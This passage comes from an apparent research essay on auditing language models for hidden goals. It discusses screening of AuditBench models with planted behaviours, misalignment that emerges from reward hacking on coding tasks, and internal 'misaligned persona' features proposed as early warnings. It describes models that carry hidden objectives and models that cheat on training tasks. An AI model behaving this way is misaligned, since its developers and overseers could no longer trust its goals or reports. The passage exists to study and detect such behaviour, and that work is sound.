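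Planting a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model has it, either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed. Counting the other six by what their developers tried to plant would measure the developers' intentions rather than the models' goals.

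Some experiments come closer to misalignment that arises unplanned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* studies models that become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers alter the training only slightly, in ways that could easily happen by accident, such as including documents about cheating. OpenAI trained models on incorrect answers and found internal features for a "misaligned persona" that distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. It suggested using such features as an early warning of misalignment.

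Such a warning could be useful even if we don't know how many goals a model has, but we couldn't tell from it whether the bad behaviour comes from one goal, a general persona or many separate habits. Marks and colleagues could compare their auditors' answers with the objective they had meant to plant. But if a goal were unplanned, one auditor might report a fondness for chocolate and another a desire to please reward models, and we would have no intended objective to check their answers against.
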